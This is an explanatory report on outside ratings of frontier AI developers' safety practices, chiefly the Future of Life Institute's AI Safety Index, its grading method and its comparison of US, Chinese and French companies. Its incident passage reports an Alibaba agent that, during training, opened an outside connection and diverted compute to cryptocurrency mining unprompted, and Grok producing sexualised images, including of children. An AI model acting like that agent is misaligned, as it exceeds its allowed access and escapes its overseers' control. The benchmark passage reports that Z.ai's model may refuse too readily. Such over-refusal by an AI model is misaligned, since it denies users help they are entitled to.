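# Cross-National Ratings of Frontier AI Developers' Safety Practices

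## What a safety rating of an AI developer measures

A safety rating of an AI developer is an outside judgement of how carefully the company handles the dangers of the models it builds. The ratings cover frontier developers, which build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The dangers are mostly severe, such as help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, or a system that acts outside its maker's control. Since 2024, several organisations have published such ratings or evidence used in them, including nonprofits in the United States and France, a social enterprise in Beijing and a research firm in California. These organisations use different evidence and do not all assess the same companies.

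The French nonprofit SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024. Its founder, Siméon Campos, wanted to "fill a hole" until governments made their own assessments (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio endorsed the project, arguing that nobody should let the companies "grade their own homework".

People also want to compare countries. A common claim in Washington is that advanced AI is more dangerous when Chinese companies build it. *Red Lines* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes a version of this claim. It describes Chinese systems as "a serious and growing threat to U.S. national security" and counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) treats safety as an area of competition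 between the United States and China, which China's industry can no longer easily regard as a side issue. Europe's version of the comparison is based on law. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than most places, so one might expect its developers to be more careful.

The American claim conflates two concerns. A capable model controlled by a rival state may threaten the United States, however thoroughly its developer tested it. A careless developer endangers everyone, including its own country. Safety ratings provide evidence about a developer's carelessness but little about the threat from a rival state.

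### The developers

Five of the developers that appear most often in the ratings are American: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which makes Grok. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best known of the ratings, ranks Mistral, a French company, as the top European developer, which makes sense only if DeepMind counts as American. Mistral is also the only European company in the index, so the index's "European" result describes a single firm.

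DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are the three Chinese companies in the Index. Other leading Chinese developers include Moonshot (which makes Kimi), ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun. A comparison of "China" with "the United States" therefore depends a good deal on which Chinese companies a rater picks.

### The documents and tests that raters look at

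A developer uses a safety framework to set out which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, an American research nonprofit, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared that September. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

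Most frontier AI safety policies follow a similar logic, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lays it out with extracts. The developer sets a capability threshold, then tests its models against it, usually before release and at intervals during training. If a model comes close, the developer tightens security around the model's parameters to prevent theft and adds safeguards against misuse. If the safeguards are not good enough, the developer holds back the release or stops development. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined, one threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

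Not every framework fits this pattern. METR notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields of use, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. An American company may now publish a framework because it cares about safety, because the law requires it, or both.

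A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Testers might ask the model difficult biology questions and compare its answers with those of experts, or have it try to attack a computer system. They might also run an uplift trial, a controlled experiment in which some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices when it assessed the biological risks of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model released in early 2025.

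A low score in such a test can be misleading, because the model may have the ability but refuse to answer, or the testers may have failed to get its best performance. Careful testers therefore work on drawing out the model's full ability, which the field calls elicitation. For instance, they use a version of the model without the trained refusals or give it extra tools. Two companies can both report that a model "passed" even if only one of them put much effort into elicitation.

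Developers usually publish results of this sort in a model card, also called a system card, a document released with a model that describes its abilities, limits and safety tests. Some of these tests may be external, meaning that people who do not work for the developer ran them. The value of external testing depends on what the testers could see, how long they had before the release, and who paid them. For that reason, the Future of Life Institute asked companies in its 2026 survey about their financial and governance ties to their evaluators.

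Whether a developer releases open-weight models matters a great deal for the comparison with China. Anyone can download the parameters (the "weights") of such a model and run it on their own machines without the developer's guardrails, the filters and monitors that a company places around a model it hosts itself. Users can also train the model further, which may remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) describes how central these models are to the Chinese industry. Companies elsewhere also release them, as Meta did with Llama 3.

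Open weights complicate any rating that bases its standards on closed models. For example, eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR examined include security against theft of the weights, which does not apply to a model whose weights the developer has published. A low mark on that item would reflect the decision to release the weights, which may well be dangerous, but it would not show that the company was negligent about security.

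### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The main promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) lists eight numbered commitments. The companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. They promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how they would stay below them. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to assign internal responsibility for these commitments and to report publicly on how they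 were carrying them out.

The commitments give companies considerable discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. It may withhold information if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It may also change its approach if it explains why. The commitments are voluntary and create no body to check compliance.

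The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the original signatories, with one company from China and one from the European Union. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported just before the Paris summit that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies had since joined. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which signatories have published safety policies. Twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025.

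| Country | Signed in May 2024 | Joined by February 2025 | Not among the twelve with a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Canada | Cohere | | |
| France | Mistral | | Mistral |
| China | Zhipu (now Z.ai) | MiniMax, 01.AI | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | | Samsung Electronics |
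| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | | Technology Innovation Institute |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither document as the kind of severe-risk framework that the other companies wrote.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, ByteDance and Tencent are missing from the table because they never signed the Seoul commitments. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, describe similar commitments that a Chinese industry alliance released in December 2024. They closely follow the Seoul text, and seventeen companies signed them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The paper also reports that DeepSeek was absent from a second round in July 2025. A reader disputed this beneath the article, saying that the second round was only a plan for future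 work and that DeepSeek and others had by then disclosed how they were carrying out the first. In either case, a rater who looks only for a Seoul signature will miss the Chinese pledge.

### Disclosure, conduct and behaviour under test

A rating can measure what a developer publishes, what it does, or how its models behave in tests. These differences are easy to miss when all three are combined into a single grade.

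Disclosure, meaning what a developer publishes, is the easiest thing to check. A rater can read the frameworks and model cards, count them, and judge how specific they are. Two raters using the same questions should reach fairly similar ratings.

Conduct is harder to rate. Raters need to know whether the company ran the tests it described, whether it gave outsiders proper access, and whether it ever delayed a release because of what they found. Most of the evidence comes from the company itself, with some from journalists and whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that it finds it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. For example, it does not grade how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

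Anyone with access to a model can test its behaviour without the developer's cooperation by sending it dangerous requests, trying known ways around its refusals and recording its responses. Behaviour is therefore the measure that depends least on a company's own account. But a model's refusal today does not show whether its developer checked for that danger before releasing it. And when the model runs on the company's servers, the tester may be measuring the company's guardrails as much as the model.

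Suppose a developer spends a month before each release testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, shows the results to its government, and publishes nothing. A rater who counts published test results would give it zero, even though its conduct might be among the best in the industry. This problem matters most for China, where regulation relies less on voluntary public documents than it does in America and Europe. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cautions, about a count of Chinese disclosures, that the companies could have run tests privately.

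### The raters

The Future of Life Institute is a US-based nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In its AI Safety Index, seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, such as bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws), grouped into six domains. The indicators cover a mix of disclosure, conduct and model behaviour. The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. When it released the latest edition, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

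SaferAI now rates the content of published safety frameworks, so its ratings mostly measure disclosure. At the time of its first ratings, most of its money came from the nonprofit Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the Index's domain on safety frameworks, although the institute's own panel decides the grades. Agreement between SaferAI and the Index about a framework is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the two were independent.

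Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, surveys Chinese research and policy on AI safety in reports such as *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, where it tests models directly. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, counted how often nine Chinese developers had published safety-test results for a specific model. METR lists frameworks and compares their contents without grading anyone. Government-backed AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere also test models.

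Other projects cover part of the same subject. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scored disclosure as early as October 2023. AI Lab Watch, by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluated leading companies' efforts to avert catastrophic risks and was last updated in September 2025. That month the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, compared the reports companies had filed under a voluntary G7 scheme.

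The dates below come mainly from the Future of Life Institute's list of past editions and the archive of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Concordia AI publishes its Spring 2024 report; sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| October 2024 | SaferAI releases its first ratings, of six companies |
| November 2024 | The Future of Life Institute releases its first Index, also of six companies |
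| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies sign parallel commitments |
| July 2025 | Second edition of the Index; Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, and Concordia AI publish a risk analysis of Chinese and foreign models |
| December 2025 | Third edition of the Index |
| May 2026 | Concordia AI reports first-quarter results from its monitoring platform |
| July 2026 | Fourth edition of the Index; SaferAI updates its ratings; Concordia AI publishes its 2026 report on China and a new version of its platform |
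| October 2026 | News outlets report SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese disclosures |

The panel for the fourth Index graded companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, so nothing a company did after that date affected its grade.

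## The AI Safety Index: how the Future of Life Institute produces its grades

The Future of Life Institute describes its Index as biannual, but in early December its home page still showed the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, as the latest. Outside experts decide the grades, but the institute's staff choose the companies, define the indicators and gather the evidence.

### Choosing the companies

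The staff began with the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They also considered whether each company was still investing in frontier models. A company that had led in the past could qualify if it kept investing. The institute wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, and it released its V4 model after the cut-off for choosing companies. The Future of Life Institute kept the company in the index for "one additional iteration" because of its sustained investment in research towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Meta had stayed in the previous edition for the same reason.

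Mistral is new to the Index, presumably because of the continental rule, since the previous edition had no European company. A global index has good reason to include one, but Mistral may have qualified because of its location rather than its capability, unlike the other companies. A company further from the frontier probably has fewer safety staff and less dangerous models. Mistral's grade is therefore weak evidence of how a European company at the frontier would behave.

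### The indicators and the evidence

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, uplift trials, independent review, external testing before release, bug bounties |
| Current Harms | 9 | Four sets of safety benchmarks, protection against harmful retraining, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, following SaferAI's criteria |
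| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for controlling very advanced AI, monitoring of models used inside the company, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, and three indicators on whistleblowing |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions and behaviour rules for models, five voluntary schemes or statements, incident reporting, openness about extreme risks, lobbying |

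Only the four sets of benchmarks come directly from testing models. The other 33 indicators rest mainly on company documents, news reports and the companies' own answers.

Each domain counts equally towards the overall grade, however many indicators it contains. If a reviewer also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, whistleblowing would make up three quarters of the Governance grade and an eighth of the overall grade, while dangerous-capability evaluations would make up one thirty-sixth of the overall grade. Reviewers are free to use other weights and may well do so, but even a reviewer who based the whole Risk Assessment grade on those evaluations could give them only a sixth of the overall grade.

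Some of the voluntary schemes suit American and European companies better than Chinese ones. One indicator is whether a company reported under the G7's Hiroshima process, and the institute notes in its evidence sheet that the three Chinese companies are not from G7 countries. For another, it lists DeepSeek and Alibaba as not having signed the Seoul commitments, although both signed the parallel Chinese commitments.

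The staff set out this evidence on grading sheets. Each indicator's sheet gives its definition, the reason for including it, any related legal provisions and an entry for each company. The staff preferred companies' own documents but used press reports for practices that companies had not disclosed. The sheets also summarise the relevant Chinese rules, so that reviewers do not assume that every government relies on voluntary public documents.

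The entries vary widely in length. On biological and chemical risks, OpenAI's entry for GPT-5.5 lists nine kinds of evidence, from 350 virology troubleshooting questions to a bounty for people who break the model's safeguards. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral consist of the words "Not Mentioned".

To fill some of the gaps, the staff emailed a survey to the companies on 20 April 2026. The institute counts 35 questions, although it told the companies there were 34. Sixteen concern whistleblowing, and the rest cover external testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety teams and plans. Companies may skip questions, and the institute publishes the answers in full. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

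A company's frank answer to the survey can count against it. OpenAI replied that many of its own teams were already using the model before outside testers finished their work. The institute criticised this in its published findings and now recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use beforehand. The four companies that ignored the survey made no such admission, but they may also have lost marks for not responding.

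### From the reviewers' grades to a letter

Six of the seven reviewers are academics. Stuart Russell (Berkeley), Sharon Li (Wisconsin-Madison), David Krueger (Montreal), Tegan Maharaj (HEC Montréal) and Yi Zeng (Renmin University of China) work on AI, and Robert Trager (Oxford) works on its governance. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Zeng, who also heads a safety institute in Beijing, is the only reviewer with a post in China, and no reviewer's biography lists a post in the European Union.

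Every reviewer receives the same evidence but grades only the domains within their expertise, from A+ to F. The grading sheets define each grade in absolute terms, so a company's grade should not depend on how its rivals perform. In Information Sharing, for instance, an A requires detailed and verifiable disclosures, full cooperation with outside evaluators and public support for stronger safety standards. A company receives an F if it withholds or distorts safety information and undermines regulation.

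The institute converts the letters into numbers on the American university scale, where an A is 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. For 2026 it published numbers only for the overall result, so anyone who wants to check the sums has to start from the domain letters. These are Anthropic's:

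| Domain | Letter | Value of that letter | Value of the next letter up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Current Harms | B- | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Existential Safety | D+ | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Governance & Accountability | B | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Information Sharing | B+ | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Average | | 2.55 | 2.90 |

Anthropic's domain grades average 2.55, but the Future of Life Institute gives it an overall score of 2.66, probably because the institute rounds scores down when it converts them to letters. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), yet its overall grade is a C+. In the previous edition, which printed numbers beside some of the domain grades, Google DeepMind's 2.68 in Risk Assessment also became a C+, and Z.ai's 0.88 in Safety Frameworks became a D-. If the institute always rounds down, Anthropic's true average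 could be anywhere from 2.55 to just under 2.90, a range that includes 2.66.

The same rule explains the grades at the bottom of the table. A D- starts at 0.7, so xAI's 0.65 is an F. Alibaba's 0.87 is a D-, even though it is closer to the 1.0 of a D. The F band is the widest, running from 0 to just under 0.7, so scores within it can differ the most. Z.ai and Alibaba received matching grades in five domains, and in the sixth, Governance, Alibaba received a D- and Z.ai an F. Z.ai still ranks higher overall, by 0.88 to 0.87, so it must have scored higher than Alibaba in at least one of the five domains where their grades match.

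A small change in score can change a company's letter grade. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31 in winter 2025, just above the 2.3 needed for a C+, and 2.28 in summer 2026, which lowered its grade to a C. The summer results table lists the C, which Axios also reported, but a sentence just above the table still gives a C+. The C is correct on the institute's own scale.

The report contains other slips. The summary of the method gives the number of companies as eight but names nine. The commentary says only OpenAI disclosed whether external tests came before or after broad internal use, but the survey appendix includes a second company's answer. The commentary also says no company ran uplift trials on the models in question, but Google DeepMind's sheet lists preliminary results from an outside laboratory's trial. That sheet draws partly on a report about an earlier model, which may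 explain the difference. None of this shows that a grade is wrong, but the tables are more reliable than the prose.

### Expert discretion and secret grades

The institute sets no weights within a domain because it wants experts to stress whatever they consider most critical. This is reasonable, since nobody knows how much a bug bounty should count relative to an uplift trial, and a fixed formula would hide the guesswork. A formula might also let companies raise their scores by doing the easiest things on the list.

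The institute acknowledges, though, that discretion makes the grades less consistent and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. Besides the problems of relying on company disclosures, it notes that the index's focus on documented practices may undervalue a company's safety culture. It also notes that the Current Harms domain probably understates real harm, because benchmarks miss harms such as self-harm linked to chatbots.

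The institute also keeps individual grades confidential. This may help reviewers be frank, but it prevents outsiders from measuring how much the reviewers disagreed. For example, an average of 2.0 from two reviewers could come from two Cs or from an A and an F.

The published comments reveal one disagreement that matters for comparing countries. When grading governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies received an F. How reviewers treat missing evidence can greatly affect the grades of companies that publish little, but readers can't tell from a single averaged letter how each reviewer treated it.

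A single reviewer can also shift a company's grade when few reviewers score each domain. In winter 2025 the institute required at least three grades per domain, but its description of the 2026 method gives no minimum. With three reviewers, one who raised a company from a D to a C in one domain would add 0.33 to the domain score and nearly 0.06 to the overall score. That would have lifted xAI from an F to a D-. Differences of less than about a tenth of a point in overall scores therefore deserve little weight. The gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Alibaba's 0.87 is far too large for one reviewer to have created.

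### The institute's own interests

In February 2026, the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules in the United States. It also circulated the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to AI training, as Semafor noted in *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). Two of the index's 37 indicators concern how companies respond to the institute's own initiatives.

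One indicator records whether a company answered the Index survey. Not answering can hurt a company's grade both because reviewers have less evidence about the company and because they can count the lack of a response against it. Cooperating with outside scrutiny is arguably a safety practice, but the institute is not neutral about whether companies should answer its own survey.

The other concerns the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute launched the statement, according to its press release (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*), which its website now dates to March 2026. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence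 Ban* (2025) also names the institute as the organiser. The winter 2025 edition of the Index described the statement as the institute's, but the 2026 sheet for this indicator calls it an open letter endorsed by a broad coalition and does not name the organiser. The reviewers may well have known anyway, and Russell had signed the statement.

Z.ai's chief executive is the only company leader on the sheet who signed. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also signed, but nobody from the other five companies did. If the indicator favours any company, it is a Chinese one. But it mostly measures agreement with a policy, since a developer could think a ban is unwise and still test its models carefully.

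Neither indicator can change the overall ranking much, though either could matter in close cases. With equal weights, each would count for a tenth of one domain and a sixtieth of the total, so raising one from an F to an A would add about 0.07 to a company's overall score. xAI, which had answered the survey for the previous edition, missed a D- by 0.05. Z.ai leads Alibaba by only 0.01, and it did well on both indicators while Alibaba did badly on both.

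The indicator on lobbying raises a broader version of the same problem. The institute campaigns for AI safety laws, and reviewers criticised OpenAI, for example, for opposing California's Senate Bill 53. A company's lobbying can affect how safely the industry develops AI, but a reviewer who thought a particular law was badly drafted might not mark a company down for opposing it. An index run by an industry group would probably not have included the item in this form.

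### Changes since the first edition

The first edition also had seven reviewers and six domains, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the indicators, companies and panel members have changed since.

The summer 2025 edition had 34 indicators. For the winter edition, the staff removed two robustness tests, one from Britain's AI safety institute and one from the technology company Cisco, because they could not repeat them on newer models. They replaced them with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. They also added indicators for the Seoul commitments, the Superintelligence Statement and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, along with the summary of Chinese rules. Five of the eight companies answered the winter survey, which Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called a win for transparency.

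For the summer 2026 index, the staff added two indicators to Current Harms, on major safety incidents and on military use, and gave reviewers information about new American state laws. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined.

The institute says it keeps the indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company over time. This is mostly true, since 35 of the 37 indicators carried over from the winter, but the two new ones make grades in the Current Harms domain harder to compare. Meta fell from a D+ to a D- in that domain. One reviewer cited its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding, which is the kind of evidence the new incidents indicator added. Part of Meta's fall may therefore come from the change in method rather than a change in its conduct.

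## The AI Safety Index: what the grades show about US, European and Chinese developers

The three highest-scoring companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) are American, but so is one of the three that failed. No company scored above a C+.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing |
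|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | China | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | US | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
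| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The widest gap between adjacent companies in this ranking is 0.69, between Google DeepMind and Meta. The three companies above the gap are American, while the six below it come from all three regions.

### The evidence behind the domain grades

In Risk Assessment, reviewers graded the safety tests that each company had published for its flagship model. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons. The experts found the model good at combining published research but weak at anything novel. Muse Spark reached Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, but the company reported that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". xAI published some results for Grok 4.1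 but did not assign the model a risk level. It also reported nothing about whether the model could automate AI research, one of the "gaping holes" that a reviewer identified.

The leaders received only a C+, partly because no company had commissioned an independent review of its tests. Anthropic had also run two uplift trials on its previous model, Opus 4.6, but none on Opus 4.7.

All three Chinese companies and Mistral received an F. Z.ai had reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on a cybersecurity test of finding flaws in real software, but it presented the score as a measure of skill, not as part of a risk assessment. Z.ai also told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no external testing before release.

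In Current Harms, three of the four sets of benchmarks are scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Stanford's HELM Safety covers problems such as social bias and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, measures how often a model refuses requests that would break regulations or company policies. TrustLLM covers honesty, fairness, privacy and similar qualities. The fourth score averages tests from the Center for AI Safety, and lower is better.

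| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

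Alibaba has the best HELM Safety score and Z.ai the best AIR-Bench score. Z.ai's model may have done well partly because it refuses too readily, since it scored only 0.46 on the part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model is helpful as well as harmless. No scores were available for Meta's Muse Spark, so these benchmarks did not contribute to Meta's D- in this domain.

The HELM Safety averages depend on whether very low scores on the test of social bias are counted. Google DeepMind's 0.87 leaves out a zero on this test, and including it would lower the average to 0.70. Mistral's 0.67 includes a score of 0.14, and leaving it out would raise the average to about 0.81. The test counts only exact matches, so very low scores may come from the format of a model's answers.

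The benchmarks are also a poor guide to severe misuse. One of the Center for AI Safety's tests consists of dangerous expert-level virology questions that a model should refuse. Lower scores count as better in the center's average, which implies that each score is the percentage of questions the model answered. DeepSeek and Mistral scored 100, Alibaba and Google DeepMind 99.5, Z.ai 98.4 and OpenAI 84. xAI, which failed overall, scored 43.9, close to Anthropic's 42.3. A developer can therefore get a C- or even a C in Current Harms with a model that answers nearly all of these questions.

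Reviewers also marked companies down for real-world harm. According to researchers cited in the grading sheet, xAI's Grok created about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, including around 23,000 of children. OpenAI and Google faced lawsuits over users' suicides. Reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved.

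In Alibaba's main incident, an AI agent called ROME opened a connection to an outside computer during training and diverted processing power to mining cryptocurrency without being instructed to. A company firewall caught it, and the researchers described it in a paper. Reviewers gave Alibaba credit for its response.

The other four domains rest mainly on documents and company conduct. In the Safety Frameworks domain, only the five American companies had published frameworks. Reviewers gave some credit to the other four companies for signing general commitments, and to Z.ai and Alibaba for having dedicated safety teams.

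The highest grade in Existential Safety was a D+. Reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" for controlling very advanced AI. These three companies scored above the rest because of their safety research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer doubted that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could be the main technical safeguard, since "detection is not prevention".

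In Governance, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and Alibaba for retaliating against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. Alibaba still received a higher grade than Z.ai and DeepSeek, which had no reported retaliation.

In Information Sharing, Anthropic was the only company to publish both its system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI published a specification, xAI published some of its system prompts, and the other companies published neither.

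### Averages by country

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, roughly a C- and a D-. But the American scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread about twice as wide as the gap between the two averages. Meta and xAI average 0.99, only a quarter of a point more than the Chinese companies.

The American company scores higher in thirteen of the fifteen possible pairings of an American company with a Chinese one. In the other two, xAI scores lower than Z.ai and Alibaba.

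Country accounts for about 43% of the variance in the eight companies' scores. Dividing them into the top three (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and the other five accounts for about 87%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the second grouping was chosen after seeing the scores, so a good fit is expected. Even so, country explains little about the scores of the other five.

The gap between the countries also varies greatly by domain. The averages below are approximate because they are calculated from the published letter grades, with an F counted as zero even if the reviewers' average was slightly higher.

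| Domain | Five US companies | Three Chinese companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
| Governance & Accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Information Sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Existential Safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current Harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 |

The gap almost disappears in Current Harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, better than Meta (D-), xAI (F) and Mistral (F). In Risk Assessment, where reviewers depended on published tests, all three Chinese companies received an F and no American company did.

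This pattern suggests that much of the American lead comes from documents, but it does not show that Chinese models are equally safe. Most of the serious incidents on the grading sheet came from American lawsuits and English-language journalism, so the sheet might have missed harm that a Chinese chatbot caused in China. The virology results also count against all three Chinese companies, although Google DeepMind did just as badly.

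Mistral is the only European company in the index, so Europe has no meaningful average. The Future of Life Institute says the European Union leads in AI regulation while its top company came last, a contrast it calls "European dissonance." European law may still have raised the American companies' grades, since the institute notes that all five of them updated their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

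### The leaders' retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all promised in some form to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds, whatever their competitors did. The panel's most serious criticism of these American leaders was that all four had since weakened or abandoned that promise.

The reviewers objected to version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had previously committed to pause unilaterally, but under the new version it would only consider a pause, depending on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI's updated framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks and that Meta had also backslid.

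One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The worry is that if every company may relax its safeguards when a rival does, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. The reviewers wanted each company to keep its promise whatever the others did, and they rejected the possible defence that pausing alone would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on.

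Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued publicly that the industry should be able to slow down or stop if necessary, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said he would back a pause. None of the companies offered to pause before the others. The Future of Life Institute points out that these statements all depend on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping at once under terms that everyone can verify.

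Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, wrote of new AI systems on the Future of Life Institute's results page that companies are "planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The evidence in the full report shows that companies have made their promises conditional, which would allow such a release, but not that any company has decided to make one.

The retreat had little visible effect on the grades. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ in winter 2025 to a B-, and Meta's rose from a D+ to a C-, while OpenAI's stayed at a C+. Only Google DeepMind's fell, from a C+ to a C. Reviewers praised the detail in Anthropic's framework and its provisions for outside review, which may have outweighed the weaker promise. A company can therefore get a good grade in this domain without firmly committing to stop.

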